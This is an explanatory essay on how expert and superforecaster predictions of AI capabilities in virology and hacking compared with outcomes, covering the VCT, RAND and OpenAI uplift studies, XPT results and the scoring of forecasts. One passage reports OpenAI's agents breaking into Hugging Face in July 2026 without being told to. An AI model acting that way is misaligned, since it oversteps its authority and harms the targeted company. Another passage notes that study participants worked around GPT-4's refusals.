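# Expert forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities in biology and hacking, and how they turned out

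## What these forecasts are and how they are judged

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Most of them expected that a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting virology experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

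The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, is one of several organizations that have collected such estimates since 2022. Researchers write a precise question about the future, people answer with a probability, a date or a quantity, and once the deadline passes, someone compares the answers with what happened. Each answer is called an elicited forecast. A capability milestone is a stated level of AI performance on a stated test, such as matching the virologists. Many of the questions are about biology and computer hacking because knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher or a network defender can also help someone who wants to do harm.

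### What people forecast

A question about "AI and hacking" can be about test scores, uplift or harm in the world. Test scores are the easiest to measure. Cybench, for instance, is a set of 40 tasks from professional-level security competitions, and a model's score is the share of tasks it solves. Uplift is how much better people do with AI than without it. It is harder to measure because it takes human participants, some with access to AI and some without. Researchers count harm in attacks, money or deaths, and it depends on many things besides AI.

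Converting an AI model's test score into an expected loss from cyberattacks takes several steps, each of which needs its own estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine risk models that do this. Each splits an attack into stages and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage results. Some of the estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see how the others answered and then answer again. In simplified form, expected yearly loss is attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × loss per success. If AI doubles the chance of success and changes nothing else, the expected loss doubles. But an AI model can also gain 20 points on a test without changing any of the four factors, if the tasks it newly solves were not what limited attackers.

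A panel can do well on one target and badly on another. One example that covers hacking is an online survey about the state of AI at the end of 2025, run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to a general audience. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, the median forecast for the top score on Cybench, a hacking test, was 62%, and the actual top score was 82%. The same panel gave a 60% chance, only slightly better than even, that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and OpenAI did. That rating is the company's judgement of what its models would let people do, so it is closer to uplift than a test score is, though it isn't decided by a trial with real people.

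In biology, the gap between how well a model does on a test and what people can do with its help is wider. Someone who correctly predicted o3's virology result and concluded that novices with LLMs would now do much better in a laboratory would have been wrong about the novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of novices with LLMs completed three core laboratory tasks in a trial that summer, while the median forecaster had expected 27%.

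Researchers who followed cybercrime forums from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025 found that the "dark AI" tools advertised to criminals there had made little impact. Most forum members lacked the basic skills to use AI effectively for crime, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has seen hacking scores rise faster than it projected. But it says these results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

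Test scores can be evidence about real events. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that hacking benchmarks and expert assessments had already given reason to think frontier models could carry out such an attack. The scores were evidence of that ability, but they didn't forecast when an attack would happen or how much damage it would do.

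### Who answers, and what a median leaves out

The 2025 biology survey included both domain experts and generalists. The domain experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The generalists were superforecasters, who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, and were not required to know any virology.

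Other surveys go to AI researchers. They know the technology, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a report on a large survey of them, says they are not known to have unusual forecasting skill. Their answers also shifted with the wording of the question. The report cites an extreme case of this among college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. Their estimates were much lower when the question came with example odds of unlikely events.

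Some panels are self-selected. The AI Digest found its 421 participants mainly through posts on X and a newsletter. About 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The group leans toward a particular view of AI and is not a representative sample of the AI profession, though it included some accomplished forecasters.

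None of these groups has a settled claim to be the best. The largest direct comparison comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants at 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Individuals in both camps comfortably beat members of the educated public. They failed to beat two crude rules: assume that nothing changes, or extend the current trend. (The rules had an advantage, since many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.)

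Narrower comparisons rank the groups of forecasters differently. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about AI in general over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters came closest to the result. The ranking seems to depend on what people are forecasting, which is another reason to keep the three targets separate.

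Whoever is on the panel, the published number is usually the median, meaning half the panel gave a higher figure and half a lower one. A good reason to use the median is that in the 2022 tournament it was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, presumably because errors in opposite directions cancel.

A median can summarize forecasts accurately without showing how widely they differ. Before the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. A quarter of the panel said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200.

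A median also hides how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. It attributes roughly half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Adding more experts to such a panel would make the estimate of the median more precise, but it would not reduce either kind of variation.

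### Settling the question

Resolving a forecasting question means deciding what its outcome was, using rules fixed in advance. A well-made question names a source, a threshold and a deadline. One example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* is whether the US Centers for Disease Control will report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu in the United States before January 1, 2026.

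AI questions are often harder to score. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category from its framework, so the question ended without an answer. Epoch AI first gave the final score on a test of everyday computer use as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%.

Strict wording can also produce results that look odd. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because the models had already been released. The decision is defensible, but a reader who saw only "unresolved" beside the question would not know that the suspension had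 happened.

Many of the most useful questions are conditional, meaning they ask for a forecast of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The median expert in the biology survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI had matched the top virology team on a test. The higher figure estimates the risk once AI reaches that milestone, not the chance that it will. This estimate was useful before any epidemic could test it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, describes how the size of the jump led the researchers to check whether existing models had reached the milestone, and they found that they had. By the experts' own numbers, the risk was then nearer 1.5% than 0.3%, unless the milestone's early arrival convinced them that the test was less telling than they had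 assumed.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because they can be checked only if their assumptions come true. The Institute's 2026 panel expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $70 billion if it is rapid. At most one of these forecasts can be checked. AI may not account for the whole difference between them, since a world with rapid AI progress may differ in other ways that affect cybercrime.

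### Scoring the answer

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The AI Digest panel's 60% forecast on OpenAI's hacking rating scored (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, because the event happened. The panel gave only 30% to a rise in OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which also happened, so that forecast scored 0.49. The average of the two is 0.325, worse than the score from always saying 50%.

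Under this formula, forecasters get their lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes the probability is p but states q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p.

The Brier score takes a very long time to distinguish between forecasters of rare disasters. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225. Both scores are nearly perfect, so they don't resolve the fivefold disagreement about the risk. A good record on shorter-term questions doesn't resolve it either, because short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

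To score a forecast of a date, we first turn it into a probability that the event happens by a given deadline. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2030 and 90% by the end of 2040, and it arrives in December 2025. Her median date was five years too late, but she had put 10% on the first two years. If that 10% is spread evenly, she gave a 5% chance of arrival by the end of 2025, so her Brier score on the question "Will it happen by the end of 2025?" is (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.90.

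That is a bad score, but it does not prove bad calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. If she gives 5% odds to each of 20 unrelated milestones, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one arrives this early, even if she is perfectly calibrated. The chance of four or more early arrivals is less than 2%, so that many would suggest she is poorly calibrated.

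A single capability arriving early is some evidence about which forecaster has the better view of the field. If one forecaster gave a 5% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2025 and another gave 40%, its arrival by then should increase eightfold the odds that the second forecaster's view is the better one.

This is hard to apply to AI because the forecasts may not be unrelated. One jump in general ability can bring several milestones forward together, and when 68 people miss the same date, that is one shared surprise. The same caution applies to the AI Digest survey, where participants could give ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. For Cybench, 70.0% of the 130 valid ranges contained it; for the revenue of three leading AI companies, only 57.7% of 111 did. Participants were overconfident on both questions, but the data cover only two outcomes, however many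 people answered.

### What a wrong date costs

Defences take time to build, so they won't be ready when a dangerous capability arrives if work on them starts only then. A software company has to find a flaw, write the patch and get customers to install it. A law requiring makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders has to pass, and then the makers have to comply. For a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, experts in the biology survey gave a median forecast of 1.25% for the yearly risk of an epidemic. The median fell to 0.4% with mandatory screening and protections against people tricking models into giving dangerous help.

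Predicting a danger too early also does harm, because repeated false warnings waste money and probably make the people who have to act on the next one less patient. Security people have been predicting a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe discusses why it never came.

For hacking, the recent worry is that forecasts put dangerous capabilities too late. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked a small group of security experts and superforecasters when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the most powerful kind of software exploit, one that spreads without any action by the victim. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti do not think this has happened yet, but they now call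 both dates conservative. They also asked about giving vetted defenders unrestricted models four months before everyone else, and several respondents doubted that this would be enough time.

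## 2022 to 2024: the first forecasts and the first uplift studies

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares these outcomes with the forecasts.

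The biggest surprises on AI came from four tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. For the Olympiad, the groups forecast when an AI would win gold. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

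| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts did better on all four tests, giving each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results were related, and counting them as one shared surprise of average size favours the experts' view of AI by about 3 to 1. If they had been unrelated, multiplying the four ratios would have favoured it by about 65 to 1.

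The experts may also have been more accurate on AI partly because they tend to expect more from technology. They were more optimistic than the superforecasters on the tournament's climate questions too, but there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. On an AI question that is still open, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

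The AI results bear on biology and hacking only indirectly, because none of the four tests measures skill in either one separately. MMLU has sections on virology and computer security, but its headline score is an average over all its subjects. Someone who underestimated general progress in 2022 would probably have underestimated virology scores too, but the tournament results don't show by how much. The tournament also included questions on bioweapons and disease outbreaks. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. The organizers kept one biological question out of the main tournament because they worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked about catastrophic risks from engineered and natural pathogens in a separate survey.

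### Older forecasts of attacks

People were forecasting biological attacks long before language models existed. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists had predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Experts surveyed by US senator Richard Lugar in 2005 put the chance of such an attack in the next five years at 50%, according to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). A 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the attack happens, so neither outcome could have shown that the experts' forecast was better than chance.

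START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, made a more elaborate attempt. Its project looked for the groups and individuals most likely to threaten the United States with chemical or biological weapons over the next decade. According to START's 2014 research brief, the project covered attacks intended to cause at least 50 casualties. *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's expert elicitation, in which ten experts each ranked the 20 most likely biological attackers from a list of 63. Al-Qaida's central organization came first with 134 points, its branch in the Arabian Peninsula second with 113, and disgruntled American scientists or technicians with access to materials third with 105.

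The researchers worried that experts asked only for a ranking would favor the examples that came most easily to mind. They therefore also asked for conditional probabilities for each of 21 possible biological attackers in turn.

There is no public record of a terrorist causing 50 casualties with a biological weapon in the United States in the decade that followed. That doesn't refute the ranking, since a list of who is most likely to attack can't be wrong about the order if nobody attacks. (One entry does look odd now. The experts put the successors of al-Qaida in Iraq 47th on the biological list and 24th on the chemical one. Islamic State, which those networks became, went on to use chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, though not against the United States.)

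Even clear probabilities would have been hard to judge. If one expert gave a 10% chance of an attack within a decade and another gave 50%, a decade without an attack would be less than twice as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Righetti cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, on the same difficulty.

### Amodei's warning to the Senate

Righetti notes that the usual explanation for why terrorists have not created epidemics is that doing so is technically difficult, so people rarely try. If that is right, an AI system that supplied the missing skill would remove the main obstacle. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023.

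*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei wrote that AI systems at the time could fill in some steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that they would fill in all of them, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

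Two accounts left out the condition that no precautions were taken, which turned Amodei's warning into a plain forecast. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a version of the same passage without the condition. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* says Amodei "predicted" that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years.

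Amodei began by roughly estimating an AI system's power, multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips grew two- to fivefold a year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency doubled every year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years.

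This calculation is a good reason to expect much better models, but a weaker reason to expect any particular skill by a particular date, because it leaves out how much improvement each missing step requires. The link between inputs and biological capabilities came from Anthropic's own study, which Amodei described to the Senate only in outline to avoid spreading dangerous details, and outsiders could not check it.

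The period he had forecast began in July 2025. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it did not claim to have shown that the model had the dangerous capability. Righetti quotes a 2025 warning from OpenAI that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Both companies were judging their own products, and neither said that AI could now supply every missing piece. LLMs also fell far short of that in the laboratory trial that summer, where 5.2% of novices with LLMs completed the three core tasks.

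Amodei was about right on when developers would start to worry seriously, but the evidence from the start of his window did not establish the capability he described. The rest of his forecast is hard to score, because developers did put guardrails in place, which made the condition he attached at least partly false, and because he gave no probability. If the capability did not appear, his Brier score would be a very good 0.04 if "substantial risk" meant 20%, but 0.36 if it meant 60%, which is worse than always saying 50%.

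### The first uplift studies

The first controlled studies of biological uplift gave people who expected slower progress firmer evidence to cite. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports on a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of attackers. The RAND Corporation ran it with the AI models available in summer 2023.

RAND had twelve teams of three people each plan a biological attack on paper. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an LLM. RAND used two LLMs, which it did not name. Three extra teams with less relevant experience worked on one of the scenarios with an LLM. Every team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

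Four biology experts and four security experts then gave each plan separate grades for biological and operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws). The researchers combined the two grades by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan graded 9 for biology and 1 for operations would score 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either its biology or its operations fail.

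Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without an LLM, and concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that LLM use lowered scores by 0.22 points on average (p = 0.64), with one model raising them by 0.12 and the other lowering them by 0.56. If those figures are right and come from an ordinary two-sided test, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.1 points to a gain of about 0.7. The exercise can therefore rule out a very large benefit from these models, but not a modest one.

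The study's weakness was that it had too few teams, with only four working without an LLM. Mouton and colleagues think that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to an LLM. According to AI CERTs, the highest-scoring plan came from the extra team chosen for its experience with LLMs. With only one such team, this may be due to chance, but we would also expect it if the benefit depended on knowing how to use the model.

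OpenAI's study had more participants and much shorter tasks. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people with at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five written research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a single session of up to five hours. Graders scored the answers for accuracy on a 10-point scale without knowing which participants had access to GPT-4.

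With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness, a measure of how much necessary detail an answer contained, rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. The gain in completeness may partly reflect that language models write at length, while people searching the web don't always write down everything they find.

OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant, but that result depended on its correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers had tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, for a total of 50 comparisons, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.1% here. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would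 have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without a correction.

Both readings are honest. The correction for multiple comparisons prevents researchers from misleading people by reporting only the most striking of 50 results. But the study was meant to be an early warning, and OpenAI points out that missing a real danger could do much more harm here than raising a false alarm. The correction makes misses more likely, so GPT-4 could have helped participants quite a lot without the result reaching significance. With about 25 people on each side of a comparison, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.7 standard deviations at the ordinary threshold. At the corrected threshold, the effect must be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance.

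The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so the figures of 0.88 and 0.25 also don't establish that AI helps experts more than beginners. The experts' version answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. Refusals appeared in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The student group was also more educated than OpenAI had intended. No participants could use GPT-4 with browsing or data-analysis tools.

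These results were compatible with Amodei's warning. He too had described the systems of 2023 as unreliable, and his claim was about how quickly they would improve. Testing that claim would have required repeating a study with later models. Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and they recommended monitoring later ones. Neither study tested whether the finding of "no significant difference" in early 2024 would still hold in 2026.

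OpenAI's study also provided a stronger argument that real-world harm would increase slowly. Participants without AI found dangerous information online more easily than the researchers had expected, yet bioterrorism has been rare. OpenAI inferred that attackers were more likely held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise in fields such as virology than by a lack of information. Neither this study nor RAND's could show whether an LLM would help a novice do laboratory work, because OpenAI's participants only wrote answers and RAND's only wrote plans.

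## The 2025 biology survey and the virology test result

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures the ability to work out why a virology experiment has failed, which is part of the expertise that OpenAI thought attackers lacked. People mostly learn this skill from colleagues. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a virologist writes about having shown other researchers pictures of cells and pages from a lab notebook to find out what to try next.

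SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, published the test with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute had already asked experts when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the test.

### How the test works

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research experience, many of them at a scientific conference. Of these, 68 wrote more than 500 questions drawn from their own experiments. Each question describes a situation in the laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions, with neither side knowing who the other was. SecureBio threw out any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322, of which 221 include an image. The test omits general molecular biology, as well as a small amount of virology that its makers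 judged too hazardous.

To get a human score for comparison, SecureBio gave each virologist only questions in the areas they had listed as specialties. The virologists averaged 22.1%.

Strict marking helps explain why experts score so low on questions about their own field. In the multiple-response format that SecureBio uses for such tests, the person or model has to select all the correct answers. If a question has five statements and any of them may be true, random guessing picks the right set about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Experts score 21.1% on a version without images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent AI model, so the images don't seem to be what makes the test hard for people.

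OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, about twice the virologists' average. But each virologist answered only a subset of the questions, so it is fairer to compare o3 with each virologist on the same questions. In that comparison, o3 beat 94% of them.

Each correct answer on the test is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio interprets the result to mean that individual experts are worse at finding this consensus than it had expected, while language models are surprisingly good at it. A model trained on the writings of the whole field has learned something like the opinions of hundreds of specialists, so it can outscore nearly all of them individually without knowing anything that no virologist knows. SecureBio also found a few questions on which AI models consistently gave answers that differed from the key, and on those it is less clear that the experts' answer should be treated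 as correct.

Models had been outscoring most virologists for some time before o3. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median virologist. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), it outscored 67% of them, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored 75%, and OpenAI's o1, released that December, outscored 89%. Nobody had published these comparisons at the time, and SecureBio worked them out afterwards.

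### The survey

The Forecasting Research Institute collected its forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The survey started in the month o1 was released, ten months after the release of the first model to outscore the median virologist. The participants did not know that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the survey, was testing AI systems on the same skill. To name a date, they had to guess both how good models already were and how quickly they would improve.

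The researchers invited about 1,500 experts, and 46 of them, or 3%, finished the survey. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critical forum post that gives these figures, argues that with so few replies the results shouldn't change anyone's mind much. The researchers had told people to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, which probably explains most of the refusals. Those willing to spend that long on forecasts about AI and epidemics are also likely to be more worried about the subject than the average virologist.

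This is a good reason to distrust the risk estimates as a summary of what biologists think, but it doesn't explain why the dates were too late. People with a special interest in AI and biology probably knew more about recent models than their colleagues did, so a fuller sample might well have produced even later dates.

On the expert panel, 24% of members had expertise only in biosecurity, 17% only in laboratory biology, and the rest in both.

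The researchers asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked for the same estimate under thirteen scenarios about what LLMs could do. In the scenarios whose results the Forecasting Research Institute charts, participants had to imagine that an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 had found a particular capability, such as matching the top virology team on the VCT or performing strongly on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Participants also forecast when AI would reach these milestones.

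### Matching the best team

Reaching the virology milestone was harder than outscoring a typical virologist. An AI model had to match the best of five teams, and a team can score much higher than its members.

Beating 94% of individual virologists didn't prove that o3 could match the best team. Suppose three virologists each know the answers to 22% of the questions, independently of one another, and whoever has the right answer always convinces the other two. Their team would score 1 − 0.78³, or about 53%, well above o3's 43.8%. Real colleagues know many of the same things and sometimes talk each other out of a correct answer, so a real team would do worse than this, though it's hard to guess how much worse.

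*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a baselining study, which measures how well people do on a test so that a model can be compared with them. Working with SecureBio, the researchers found that o3's performance on the virology test as of April 2025 matched that of the top virologists.

Most participants had expected this to happen after 2030. Both experts and superforecasters made this error, as both groups expected the capabilities in the survey to take until about 2030 or longer. Most experts thought the capabilities would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040.

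A participant who answered in mid-January 2025 with a median date of the end of 2030 would have given the milestone about a 3% chance of arriving by the end of April 2025. This assumes she thought that, until the milestone arrived, its chance of arriving was the same every month. Her median was 71.5 months away and the end of April was 3.5 months away, so the chance was 1 − 0.5^(3.5/71.5). Participants who made the same assumption but had a later median would have given it a lower chance.

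The researchers say only that AI has "likely" met the milestone for long-form questions too. So AI had reached one of the thirteen scenarios, and probably a second, by the time the survey came out in July 2025.

Accounts of the timing differ slightly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* says that LLMs achieved some of the capabilities "in the months after" the survey. TIME writes that Donoughe's test showed the bar "had already been met", which was true when the article was published but may not have been when the participants answered. No published evidence shows that any model available during the survey matched the best team. The nearest candidate is o1, but its 89th percentile ranking compares it with individuals rather than teams.

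(A pedant could also object that the Institute labels its chart with the date when AI will "outperform" the top team, while its finding is that o3 can "match" a group of top virologists. This could move the milestone by some months, but not to the 2030s. SecureBio later tested an unreleased model that beat the VCT score of every model it had tested before.)

Even on the timing most favourable to the participants, o1 was already scoring near the top of the range for individual virologists during the survey. For a date after 2030 to be right, AI would have had to take at least five more years to improve from there to the level of the best team. OpenAI's models did so in about four months, the time between the releases of o1 and o3. Someone who had seen o1's score in January 2025 would probably not have forecast a date after 2030, so a large part of the error seems to come from not knowing what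 AI could already do.

### What the risk estimates imply

The median expert put the baseline risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or about one every 330 years. That estimate rose to 1.5% a year, or about one every 67 years, if AI matched the top team on the VCT. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

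The 0.3% and the 1.5% constrain each other, and it is easiest to see how with one person. Imagine an expert who gives exactly the median answers and who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will reach the milestone by the first quarter of 2026. Her overall risk has to be an average of the risk with the milestone and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.3% = 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × (risk without the milestone)

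The first term on the right is 0.075%, which is a quarter of her total risk estimate, even though she considers the milestone very unlikely to be reached. That leaves 0.225% for the second term, so the risk without the milestone is 0.225% / 0.95, or about 0.24%.

Now she learns that AI has reached the milestone. If that is all she has learned, her estimate for 2028 should rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. She had already taken AI progress into account, but she gave this scenario a weight of only 5%, and the weight is now 100%.

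The equation also limits the probability she could have given the milestone. At 20%, the first term is 0.20 × 1.5% = 0.3%, which equals her overall risk, so the risk without the milestone would have to be zero. Above 20%, her answers contradict each other. An expert who expected AI to match the virologists within a year would have had to give a higher overall risk or a smaller increase in risk from the milestone. The late dates experts forecast for the milestone therefore kept the 0.3% down, and a panel with consistent answers and the same view of the danger would have started with a higher figure if it had known how close the models were.

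She can legitimately give an estimate other than 1.5%, because she learned more than that AI had reached the milestone. The survey asked her to imagine an evaluation in early 2026, but o3 passed in April 2025. She may conclude that the test was easier than she had believed, and that passing it is less dangerous. Or she may conclude that AI is moving faster than she had believed and will be far more capable by 2028, which would raise her estimate above 1.5%. To be coherent, she has to give the estimate she would have given before the result if the survey had asked about a pass in April 2025, which it didn't.

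This arithmetic doesn't have to hold for a group's medians, even if every member's forecasts are coherent. The table shows forecasts from three invented experts. In each row, the overall risk is the correct weighted average of the other two.

| | Chance of milestone | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Expert B | 5% | 1.5% | 0.24% | 0.3% |
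| Expert C | 30% | 3% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Median | 30% | 1.5% | 0.24% | 0.3% |

The risk without the milestone can't be calculated from the other three medians. The milestone contributes 0.30 × 1.5% = 0.45%, which is more than the overall risk of 0.3%, so the risk without it would have to be negative. This can happen without anyone in the table making a mistake, because the medians in the bottom row come from different people. The person with the median view of how soon AI will reach the milestone is not the one with the median view of how dangerous it is.

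This matters for the survey's most quoted result. TIME's headline was that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, and its article attributes the figures to the "average" expert, though they are medians. In the table, the median risk also rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. But expert A's estimate rises by a factor of 1.5, B's by 5 and C's by 1.9, so the typical expert in the table expects the risk to roughly double. The real panel may have been more uniform than my three invented experts, but the two medians aren't enough to show that.

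Later forecasts give some idea of whether people raised their estimates once the milestone was public. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters after o3's result came out, and their median for 2028 was again 0.3%. Their question was slightly broader, so a panel that shared the earlier experts' views and answered consistently should have given a much higher figure. But these were different people, who may simply have thought the danger was lower. Asking the original experts again would be a better test, and the Institute told TIME it planned to do so.

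### Whether a written test can show laboratory ability

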